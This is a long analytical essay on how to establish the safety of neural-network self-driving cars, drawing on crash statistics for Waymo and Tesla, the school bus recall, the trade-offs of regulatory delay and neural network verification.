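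Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. Their imagined test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles an hour, would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Finer comparisons required billions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. In their abstract, which Schneier reprints, they conclude that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars to the public.

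A good system can also easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22 percent chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the company needs about 395 million miles in total. Koopman explained this on the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, when Waymo had driven 25 or 30 million miles. He thought nobody would know how Waymo's death rate compared with the human rate until it had driven about a billion.

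Fleets have grown far beyond the 100-car test fleet that Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its website. An earlier version of the same page put the total at 220.6 million at the end of March. The test fleet would have taken more than two years to drive the roughly 50 million miles that Waymo added in those three months.

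Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, however, and the RAND argument was about proof before release. A company subject to the ban would have to collect its miles with a separate check or a human supervisor in place. Data from those miles would reflect how the network and its safeguard performed together, and the company would still have to show how the network behaves on its own.

### What Waymo's record shows

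On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced the newest figures, which compare those 271.3 million miles with human driving in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and traffic volumes for each area, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They then estimated how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

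By that estimate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars had about 183, a reduction of 82 percent. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are 58 and 3, a reduction of 95 percent. Accounting only for chance, a standard Poisson calculation gives a range of 79 to 85 percent for the first reduction and about 85 to 99 percent for the second. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, against an expected 93. Among the main crash types, the reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169.

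These comparisons use the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers that covered 56.7 million miles. Independent research is important because Waymo chose the method and supplied the mileage data.

The most thorough outside study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report real crashes to anyone. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes involving various operators and judged whether a reasonable person would have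 called the police for each one. They answered yes or maybe for 64 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with injuries, the ratio is 0.19 (interval 0.11 to 0.32). Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's cars the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in another 5.

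The study isn't wholly independent of the industry. Waymo supplied the mileage, the operators wrote the crash descriptions, and Teoh and Kidd have co-written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows why the descriptions matter. Jang used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators, and compared the results with the boxes the operators had ticked on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way from the operator's description. The form named a police agency in 512 crashes, but in 237 of these the description didn't mention the police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report to them.

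Human readers could make similar mistakes. Teoh and colleagues found a note of police involvement in 16 percent of the crashes they had classed as not worth reporting. It would be close to a worst case if that share held for Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes belonged in the count. Waymo's total would then rise from 64 to about 113, but the reduction would still be about 44 percent, down from 68.

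About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Across all driverless operators, Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the difference in how often a crash causes injury. In the IIHS data, 45 percent of the crashes with people in the Waymo involved an injury or possible injury, compared with 19 percent when it was empty. If crashes with empty cars had involved injuries as often as those with occupied ones, the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74 percent. Sending an empty car across town spares a driver the risk, but it also adds traffic, and passengers need to know their own risk.

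The choice of human drivers for comparison makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's figure covers the dense districts where its cars drive and is adjusted for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure includes Oakland and many quieter suburbs and isn't adjusted. Waymo's choice is probably fairer for San Francisco. A comparison deliberately unfair to Waymo sets its own broad count of injury crashes in all its cities, 0.67 per million miles, against the overall IIHS rate for human drivers, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower.

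National statistics often count crashes per mile, but a robotaxi company counts its own cars that crash. Since an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi's rate with 1.9 instead of 3.3 is a common mistake that makes the robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

### Is the average driver the right comparison?

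Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS results under a headline calling the human safety bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues argue more mildly that beating the human average doesn't prove a car is safe, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. It also includes old cars. To account for the age of the cars, researchers from the reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) recounts that Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than human drivers of the latest cars. Newer cars therefore account for little of Waymo's advantage. Comparing Waymo with careful drivers is harder, because nobody has a good figure for how far sober and attentive people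 drive.

Schneier quotes a co-writer of *Driving Intelligence* who rejects the whole approach. He argues that a drug company whose patients died during a trial could not defend itself by saying that people die of cancer anyway. Several readers replied under Schneier's post that drug trials have a control group for this purpose, and that researchers stop a trial when patients on the drug do worse than the others. They are right about the statistics, but pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. Trial doctors also investigate individual deaths to learn whether the drug caused them, and individual crashes likewise need to be explained even when the average safety record is good.

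The evidence is now strong that Waymo's cars have, on average, fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate, and no plausible correction reverses that. In Templeton's terms, Waymo is a largely opaque system with a far better record than his.

Waymo's published record does not yet show whether its driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 for every 50 million. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have had a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance. Over 271 million miles, the human figure is about six, but Waymo's published total combines deaths with serious injuries. If all three of its most serious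 crashes were fatal, its count would be below the human figure, but the difference could be due to luck. If none was fatal, the record would be good evidence of a lower death rate.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla's numbers are much weaker evidence. Over the past year its chief executive, Elon Musk, and other leaders have cited statistics that they say prove its supervised system, Full Self-Driving, is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) carries Reuters' findings from its May 2026 examination of the claim. Tesla counted crashes in which airbags deployed for cars using the system, but used a US crash rate that included much milder accidents for everyone else. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is considerably older and lacks newer safety equipment.

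Human-driven cars have about 4 police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about 1 in which the car's own airbag deploys, according to figures from Waymo and the IIHS. Because of the first mismatch, Tesla's method would make average human drivers look roughly four times safer than average.

On 15 June, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA calling the analysis "weak and misleading". They asked the agency to say by 7 July whether it had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the crash data behind them. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter, and Tesla did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* reports that, soon after the Dutch approval, a Tesla manager had told Swedish regulators that the system could save 32,000 lives. That figure was for the United States and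 was based on the assumption that Teslas running the system replaced every vehicle in the country. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures".

Even a better-calculated crash rate for Tesla's system would measure the network and the human driver together, because the driver is supposed to catch the network's mistakes. A network that made a dangerous error every 500 miles could have an excellent crash record if drivers caught nearly all of those errors. Drivers can also switch the system on when the road is easy and take over when it gets difficult. To document the network, Tesla would need to publish how often and where drivers intervened, and what would probably have happened if they hadn't.

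Most driverless companies don't publish enough data for outsiders to judge their safety. US rules require them to report crashes but not miles. The IIHS study found 41 crashes serious enough to report to the police among Cruise's driverless cars, nearly all of them in 2023, the year the company stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without the mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that was a high crash rate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls the national data system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to report monthly mileage for each location, with supervised and driverless miles listed separately.

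### The school bus fault

A fleet can have a very good average safety record and still repeatedly do one dangerous thing. The clearest example is Waymo's trouble with stopped school buses.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing. Waymo filed the formal recall, number 25E084, on 10 December, after updating the affected cars. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 3,067.

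On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo reported the update complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency mentions "a large number" of incidents, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total is not public. The inquiry is not a finding against Waymo, which says in the same article that it has had no citations since March.

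None of this appears in Waymo's crash statistics. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and a car that passes a bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to a crash rate. During the same period, the company's figures for injured pedestrians were among its best. Both records can be accurate because usually no child is stepping out in front of the bus, so a car can repeat the mistake many times before anyone gets hurt.

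The number of incidents doesn't show whether the update helped, either. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, well over a third of all its driverless miles to that point. A fleet growing that fast can have more incidents after an update even if each car makes the mistake less often. People were also watching for the mistake by then, which could raise the count. To measure the change, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

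Counting a car's encounters with a specific situation would document its behaviour better than counting miles. The rule of three also applies to encounters, so a car that stops correctly for 3,000 school buses in a row has, with 95 percent confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. A company could collect some of those encounters on a test track, varying the buses, lights, weather and positions of the stop arm, but it would first have to think of testing school buses. Understanding the network might help the company identify situations in which the car is likely to fail before it fails on the road.

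In his 2016 article for Robohub, Templeton warned that engineers can correct a neural network's error without knowing how they corrected it or whether the correction will work in other cases. Waymo hasn't said that a neural network caused the school bus fault, so the case doesn't prove him right. It does show that an announced fix needs to be tested before anyone relies on it.

### New cities, other weather

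Human crash rates and Waymo's advantage over them both vary by place. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent below it in San Francisco. Part of that difference may come from comparing the city with its suburbs. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in about half a million miles, too few to support a conclusion. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

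Waymo's safety page compares results for only five of the 15 metropolitan areas where the company operates, and Waymo acknowledges that these five get no appreciable snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where a mistake at 65 miles an hour does more damage. The 271 million miles therefore provide no direct evidence about driving on a snowy freeway. They may provide indirect evidence, since a company that has handled five cities well has probably learned how to prepare for a sixth, but a regulator would have to guess how strong that evidence is.

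Even within a familiar city, an average can hide poor performance at certain times of day. Jang describes an earlier study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven ones. The automated vehicles did better in most conditions, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as frequent when turning. The sample mixed driverless cars with driver assistance systems, so these figures don't measure Waymo's performance. Jang's own comparison, which covered only driverless cars, found that turns across oncoming traffic accounted for a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. To document its network's behaviour, a company would still have to publish separate results for dusk, but Waymo says it lacks the human traffic data to adjust for the time of day.

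### When the software changes

All the calculations so far assume that the driver stays the same, but Waymo's 271 million miles go back years, and its software has changed since the first of them. On the podcast, Koopman gave the extreme case of a company that drives 300 million miles without a death and then makes a change that leaves its cars a tenth as safe as a human driver, a danger nobody could predict from the earlier miles.

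New miles would reveal whether a software update had made the cars more dangerous, but how soon depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an update doubled Waymo's rate of injury crashes from its present 0.67 per million miles. By the same method as before, the company would need roughly 13 million miles to detect the change with 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. At its spring 2026 pace, it would cover that distance in just over three weeks if every car had the update. If the update doubled only the rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which is now about 1 per 90 million miles, detecting the change would take about 770 million miles, or nearly four years, and Waymo will have changed the software again long before then.

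A strict supporter of the bar could conclude that each update should restart the count of miles. Under that rule, no company could document its network's effect on deaths, and companies would have a reason to delay repairs. For example, a company that found its cars passing stopped school buses would lose its whole record if it fixed the problem.

Koopman suggests a more workable way to read a long record. If a company has had 10, 20 or 50 serious mishaps over a very long distance while continually changing its software, its mishap rate reflects how well it tests and releases changes, as well as how any one version drives. He thinks this argument might be credible, though he said at the time that no company was close to having enough miles for it. Waymo's steady results over several years and many software versions are some evidence that it manages changes well, while the continuing school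 bus incidents are evidence against that.

Waymo doesn't treat its crash record as sufficient either. Its safety page describes the comparison with human drivers as a check made after release, not a way to establish what level of safety is acceptable. The company relies on its pre-release acceptance criteria to establish that level.

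## What waiting would cost, and who wants speed

While a company documents a neural network, people do the driving instead, and some of them cause fatal crashes. If the network would have caused fewer, the proposed bar would lead to more deaths. Waiting also costs companies money, and governments worry that other countries will get ahead. Pointing out that companies want to make money doesn't answer the argument about lives, because a company can profit from something that also saves lives.

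### Waiting for near perfection

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths in each future year with and without automated cars. The user chooses how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive and how quickly they spread. The user also chooses how safe automated cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether those already sold can get the improvements. Kalra and Groves say the model does not predict any of these inputs.

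A companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, uses the model to compare two policies. One allows automated cars to be sold when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other makes buyers wait until the cars are 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through two of the report's 500 scenarios. If sales begin in 2020 with cars that are 10 percent safer, the cars become about 90 percent safer by 2035, drive 80 percent of American miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If sales begin in 2040 with cars that are already nearly perfect, people trust them sooner and the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

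Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's finding that the permissive policy saved more lives under nearly all conditions in the short term and under all conditions in the long term. One reason is that Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve mainly by driving, so a small test fleet would improve slowly. Waiting could save about as many lives only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

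That now looks less implausible, because Waymo reached its current record on injury crashes while driving less than 0.01% of American miles. A company may be able to make large safety gains while its fleet is still small, though this doesn't make waiting harmless.

RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work. Readers don't have to rely on that assurance, because they can change the model's inputs and compare the results. A more serious limitation, for anyone using the model to argue against the bar, is that both policies depend on the regulator knowing how safe the cars are. RAND acknowledges in its article that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car was safer than a human driver. Under the bar, a company that had documented a 10 percent improvement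 could start selling its cars the next day, without waiting for near perfection, so the model is evidence against the bar only to the extent that documentation takes time.

### Ending the trial early

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in *The New York Times* that there is already enough evidence to make expanding driverless cars quickly a public health imperative. Researchers sometimes end a medical trial early because the treatment is working so well that it would be wrong to keep giving other patients a placebo, and Slotkin thinks Waymo's results have reached this point. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that the company's data on its first 100 million miles looked "almost" too good to be true when he saw them. He also said that driverless cars might eventually stop crashes from being a leading cause of death in the United States.

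Schneier wrote that the op-ed "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo", though he found both it and the opposite argument about drug trials compelling. The analogy with trials is good, but it supports less than Slotkin wants. The committees that stop trials are normally independent of the drug's maker, and they demand stronger evidence to stop early than at the planned end, because checking results repeatedly raises the chance of mistaking luck for a real effect. Waymo's injury record would probably pass such a strict test, but its record on deaths, the harm Slotkin hopes to eliminate, would not yet pass.

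A trial also tests only one drug. Stopping it early doesn't get other companies' drugs for the same disease approved, and Waymo's record similarly gives a regulator very little evidence about a network from Tesla or Wayve. Slotkin seems to accept this. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) describes a May letter from him and other doctors, most of which a supporter of the bar could sign. The doctors want states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment where the data support it, and they object to efforts to block robotaxis in places such as New York and Massachusetts. But they also want the federal government to make every company report more data, in a standard form, so that people can compare companies.

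### What a year's delay costs

Suppose human drivers in the United States would cause D deaths a year, a network would take over a share s of all miles, and its risk per mile would be r times the human average. A year's delay then costs

D × s × (1 − r)

lives. With 39,000 deaths a year, a 1 percent share of the miles and a risk 20 percent below the human average, that is 39,000 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 78 lives. If the network's risk is instead 20 percent above the human average, r is 1.2 and the answer is −78, so the same year of delay saves 78 lives.

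Whether waiting kills people or saves them therefore depends on r, the number that documentation is supposed to establish. Anyone who says that the bar would increase or reduce deaths has already assumed a value for r.

The size of the effect depends on s, the share of driving done by automated vehicles. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026. At that rate, it would account for about 0.006 percent of American driving over a year.

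| Share of US miles | Risk 20% above human | Risk 20% below human | Risk 90% below human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006% (Waymo's pace in spring 2026) | Delay saves 0.5 lives a year | Delay costs 0.5 | Delay costs 2 |
| 1% | Delay saves 78 | Delay costs 78 | Delay costs 351 |
| 80% | Delay saves 6,240 | Delay costs 6,240 | Delay costs 28,080 |

At today's scale, then, stopping Waymo for a year would cost about two lives even if its cars were nearly perfect. Injuries are a bigger consideration. By the company's own estimates, the same pause would lead to about 630 more crashes with injuries, roughly 40 of them serious or fatal. (On the loose reading of the bar, Waymo wouldn't have to stop.)

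A delay now could still lead to many more deaths later. If it set the whole growth of driverless cars back by one year, then by the end of 2070 they would have saved only as many lives as they would otherwise have saved by the end of 2069. The loss would be the lives they would have saved in 2070, which is about 28,000 if by then they drive 80 percent of the miles with a tenth of the human risk. Twenty years at that rate come to roughly 560,000 lives, close to the gap of 520,000 between RAND's two scenarios. But a year of paperwork in 2026 would not necessarily leave driverless cars a year behind in 2070. Companies can keep improving their networks with a checker or a human supervisor in place, and they may grow faster afterwards if the public trusts them more.

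### Can a regulator learn by letting the cars drive?

Suppose a network would drive 1 percent of American miles for ten years, and a regulator thinks it equally likely to be 20 percent safer or 20 percent more dangerous than human drivers, a difference of 78 lives a year either way. If the regulator allows it immediately, the expected number of lives saved is zero. If the regulator spends the first year on documentation and then allows the network only if it is safer, the expected number is 351, half of the 702 lives that a safer network would save in the remaining nine years. On these figures, waiting saves more lives in expectation unless the regulator is already about 91 percent sure that the network is safer.

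That calculation assumes that a dangerous network stays on the road for all ten years. If the regulator would find out and withdraw it within a year, letting it drive at once is better whenever the odds are even slightly in its favour, because it can do at most one year of harm. Showing a 20 percent reduction in deaths takes about 12 billion miles, which a fleet that drove 1 percent of American miles would cover in less than five months. Covering that distance at Waymo's present pace would take about 60 years, but over those years a network with a risk 20 percent above the human average would cause about 30 extra deaths.

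This is a strong argument for growing gradually instead of imposing a bar. While the fleet is small, mistakes about the death rate are hard to detect but do limited harm, and once it is large they show up soon. The argument holds only if somebody records mileage as well as crashes, a regulator is willing to act on the data, and the fleet grows slowly enough for the evidence to keep up. Waymo has to build or buy each car it adds, but a company like Tesla could in principle use one software update to make many of the cars it has already sold to private owners driverless. Any benefit or harm would then come before there was enough data to tell which it was.

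### Other ways to save lives

Critics of the public health argument reply that governments already know how to reduce road deaths. They could lower speed limits, redesign dangerous roads, license drivers more strictly and improve public transport. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that road deaths recently rose in the United States while they continued to fall in the rest of the developed world. North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* lists the availability of less risky alternatives as one of five factors engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

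If these measures cut the human death rate by a quarter, a network with a risk 20 percent below today's human average would be about 7 percent more dangerous than the people it replaced. But a government can lower speed limits and admit safe networks at the same time, and keeping networks off the road does not lower speed limits. The reply is more useful for testing whether people who object to delay are sincere. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces that carmakers will get more time to comply with a rule on automatic emergency braking, a technology already on sale. That extension is hard to reconcile with the view that a year's delay to driverless cars is intolerable.

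### After a bad failure

Another reply is that one terrible crash could turn the public against every driverless car. In August 2023 California regulators voted to let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, run their robotaxi services in San Francisco around the clock. That October a hit-and-run driver in the city knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her. Firefighters found her pinned underneath. Cruise stopped operating before the end of the year.

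Kalra herself told RAND that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and might cause the greatest loss of life of all. She concluded that the right time to introduce the cars is probably when their safety is somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The public may well want safer cars than she would require. North Dakota University System cites a survey by City, University of London, in which only 18 percent of people were comfortable with driverless cars that were only as safe as the average driver. Sixty-one percent wanted them to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision.

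How much caution this justifies depends on how far the damage from a scandal spreads and whether documentation would prevent the scandal. If a scandal would set the whole industry back five years, a one-year delay to avoid it makes sense only if it cuts the chance of a scandal by more than 20 percentage points. Cruise's collapse did less damage than that, as Waymo kept going and has grown a great deal since. But that is only one case, and a child's death might have a different effect. Documentation would have helped Cruise only if its engineers had tested what the car did after a collision with a person underneath it.

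### People who never agreed

Unlike its passengers, pedestrians near a robotaxi have not chosen to take part. North Dakota University System puts informed consent and voluntary acceptance first among its five factors, and argues that it is generally wrong to impose a hazard on others without their knowledge or consent. Applied strictly, this principle would rule out an undocumented network even if it turned out to be safer than human drivers, because the people around the vehicle have not consented to the risk.

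Requiring each pedestrian's consent would rule out human drivers too, since no pedestrian has agreed to share a crossing with a drunk driver or a newly licensed teenager. Societies let elected governments set the conditions for imposing such risks, through licences, traffic law and compulsory insurance, and they could give the same collective consent to neural networks. If a network injures fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, keeping it off the road also exposes pedestrians to a greater risk that they didn't agree to. The North Dakota essay makes a version of this point in discussing whether people might one day have a duty to use driverless cars, and it counts a large reduction in the risks that drivers impose on others as a reason for such a duty.

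Part of the objection still holds, because a government can't give meaningful consent on the public's behalf if only the company knows how often its cars fail. The essay's last factor, fairness, also matters, since average safety in a city could improve while cyclists or wheelchair users became less safe. Both points support requiring companies to publish how their cars affect people outside them, broken down by group. They give less support to barring neural networks from driving until their behaviour is well documented.

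### Why companies are in a hurry

Companies find end-to-end learning attractive largely because it is cheap to start with. A company with a modular system pays people to label the cars and pedestrians in huge numbers of pictures, and pays programmers to write the code that joins the stages. An end-to-end network learns directly from recordings, so the company can "reduce staff size and increase velocity", as Koopman told Yoshida. Muñoz says the approach turns the coordination of many subsystems into a data problem, provided there is enough data.

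Koopman says that getting the first 90 percent of a robotaxi working takes much less work with end-to-end learning. The approach reduces work early, when a company needs to impress investors and customers, but adds work later, when engineers have to find out why the car fails in unusual situations. Cummings likewise says that end-to-end learning "makes for great demos". A demonstration consists mostly of normal driving, where she expects these networks to do well. Koopman adds that a new model tends to look better than the old one partly because nobody has had time to discover its problems.

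Suppliers are drawn to end-to-end AI but also see its difficulties. At a conference in Vienna in 2025, a sales executive at the chip maker Infineon said he was convinced that it would lead to driverless cars, but that engineers couldn't trust its output blindly. The technology chief of Bosch's mobility business presented a design that kept separate stages but trained them together. When an audience member asked how readable the links between the stages were, he either had no good answer or, in Yoshida's view, hadn't understood the question.

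Companies also press regulators in public. In November 2025 the RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, was assessing Tesla's supervised driving system. On 22 November Tesla posted on X, asking its drivers to thank the RDW and tell it how excited they were about the schedule. The RDW thanked those who had written and asked others not to, because the messages were wasting its customer service staff's time. It also said the messages would not affect whether Tesla met the schedule.

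### The race between countries

The US government itself wants speed. A September 2026 strategy for automated vehicles came with a promise to build them "at the speed of Trump", according to Guthrie (2026) in *US DOT says automated vehicles will be built*. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, says the rules have to change if America is to "lead the way".

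Several changes concern equipment for human drivers. On 26 June NHTSA proposed to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive. Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that these cars would still have to stop within the same distance, measured from when the software sends the braking command instead of from when a foot presses the pedal. In July Morrison said the agency would "absolutely" consider ending the steering-wheel requirement too, but he gave no timing, according to Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026). Tesla has begun producing the Cybercab, which has neither a wheel nor pedals.

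On 30 July NHTSA gave Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, the first exemption for a commercial service using cars without these controls. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) puts the exemption's limit at 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time. It had recalled all of them earlier that month to update their software after one struggled in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

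Removing the steering wheel and pedals matters less to the proposed bar than it may seem, because a robotaxi's passengers were never supposed to supervise it and might press a pedal by accident. But a car without controls can't fall back on a human driver, so if its network has no separate checker, the network alone controls the car. A stopping-distance test shows that the brakes work when the software applies them, but not whether the software will apply them when a child steps out. NHTSA says it is developing separate requirements for how driverless cars behave in traffic, but it has started to remove the old equipment rules before those requirements exist.

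The agency also gave up a source of documentation when, on the day it proposed the brake change, it withdrew its plan for AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would have reported and published data in return for possible exemptions. Crowell quotes a carmakers' association warning that for most companies the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits, and NHTSA concluded that few would join. The National Safety Council had asked for the programme to be compulsory. It said that "unproven" technology should not operate on public roads where conditions are unpredictable, a position close to the proposed bar.

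A country can compete without loosening its rules in this way. *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard* (Huang, 2026) reports that China was moving a mandatory national safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving towards approval in the same month that the US was considering cars without steering wheels. It also reports that suppliers hoped, in both cases, that clearer rules would bring robotaxis to market sooner. Transport Topics reports that General Motors dropped its Origin, a vehicle without certain manual controls, in 2024 partly because it didn't know what regulators would allow.

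Opponents of driverless cars have interests of their own. Transport workers' unions opposed the Zoox exemption, while its supporters included cyclists and disability groups. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, blames the lawyers, who earn money from crashes. Almost everyone in this debate has a financial motive, so having one isn't enough to discredit a position.

Commercial pressure can lead a company to release a network early, but it isn't evidence of how the network drives. Waymo and Tesla both want to expand, yet when outsiders checked their crash figures, Waymo's largely held up and Tesla's did not. The outsiders needed the data to check the calculations and tell which figures to believe.

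## What inspecting the network can show

Crash records can't show how a network will behave in fog unlike any it has encountered, or after its makers retrain it. A supporter of the proposed bar might look for the answer in the network itself, since its makers can read every weight. They can try to prove things about it mathematically, test it in simulated scenarios, or study its internal signals and the explanations it generates. Each approach can now produce useful documents, but on much narrower questions than whether the car will drive safely.

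### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. For a network f, the property has the form

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y

where X is the set of inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. Engineers give the weights, X and Y to a program called a verifier. It returns a proof, or a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y), or it runs out of time.

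The simplest verifiers push ranges of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. Take an invented network with one input x, the thickness of fog from 0 to 1, and one output, the steering error in degrees that the fog causes. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, 2x) and h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1)

and its output is h₁ − h₂. Units of this form, which replace negative numbers with zero, are called ReLUs. Suppose the car stays in its lane if the error is between −1.6 and 1.6 degrees. As x runs from 0 to 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output must then lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. Since 2 is over the limit, the calculation proves nothing.

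This network is actually safe, because its error never exceeds 1 degree. The calculation went wrong because it paired the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which never occur at the same thickness of fog. Splitting the range of x into quarters fixes this. Between x = 0.75 and x = 1, h₁ lies between 1.5 and 2 and h₂ between 0.5 and 1, so the output lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The next quarter down gives the same limits, and in the two lowest quarters the output stays between 0 and 1. These four calculations prove the property for every thickness of fog, including those nobody tested.

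Splitting the input range into pieces is easy with one input, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and halving the range of each would create 2 to the power of 150,528 pieces. Modern verifiers handle this with tighter bounds and careful selection of where to split.

### How large a network can be

Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early success. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs and only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Checking one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. The same checks are now a standard exercise, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled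 all 186 within a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47, so these small, much-studied networks fail about a quarter of the checks.

The competition also included far larger networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe many of the properties in more detail in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

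| Network | Size | Property | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 weights, 5 inputs | Turn advice obeys a set rule | 139 proved, 47 disproved, of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million weights | Label of one photo survives changes to its pixels | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Cut-down object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one box still finds the object | 66 proved, of 72 |
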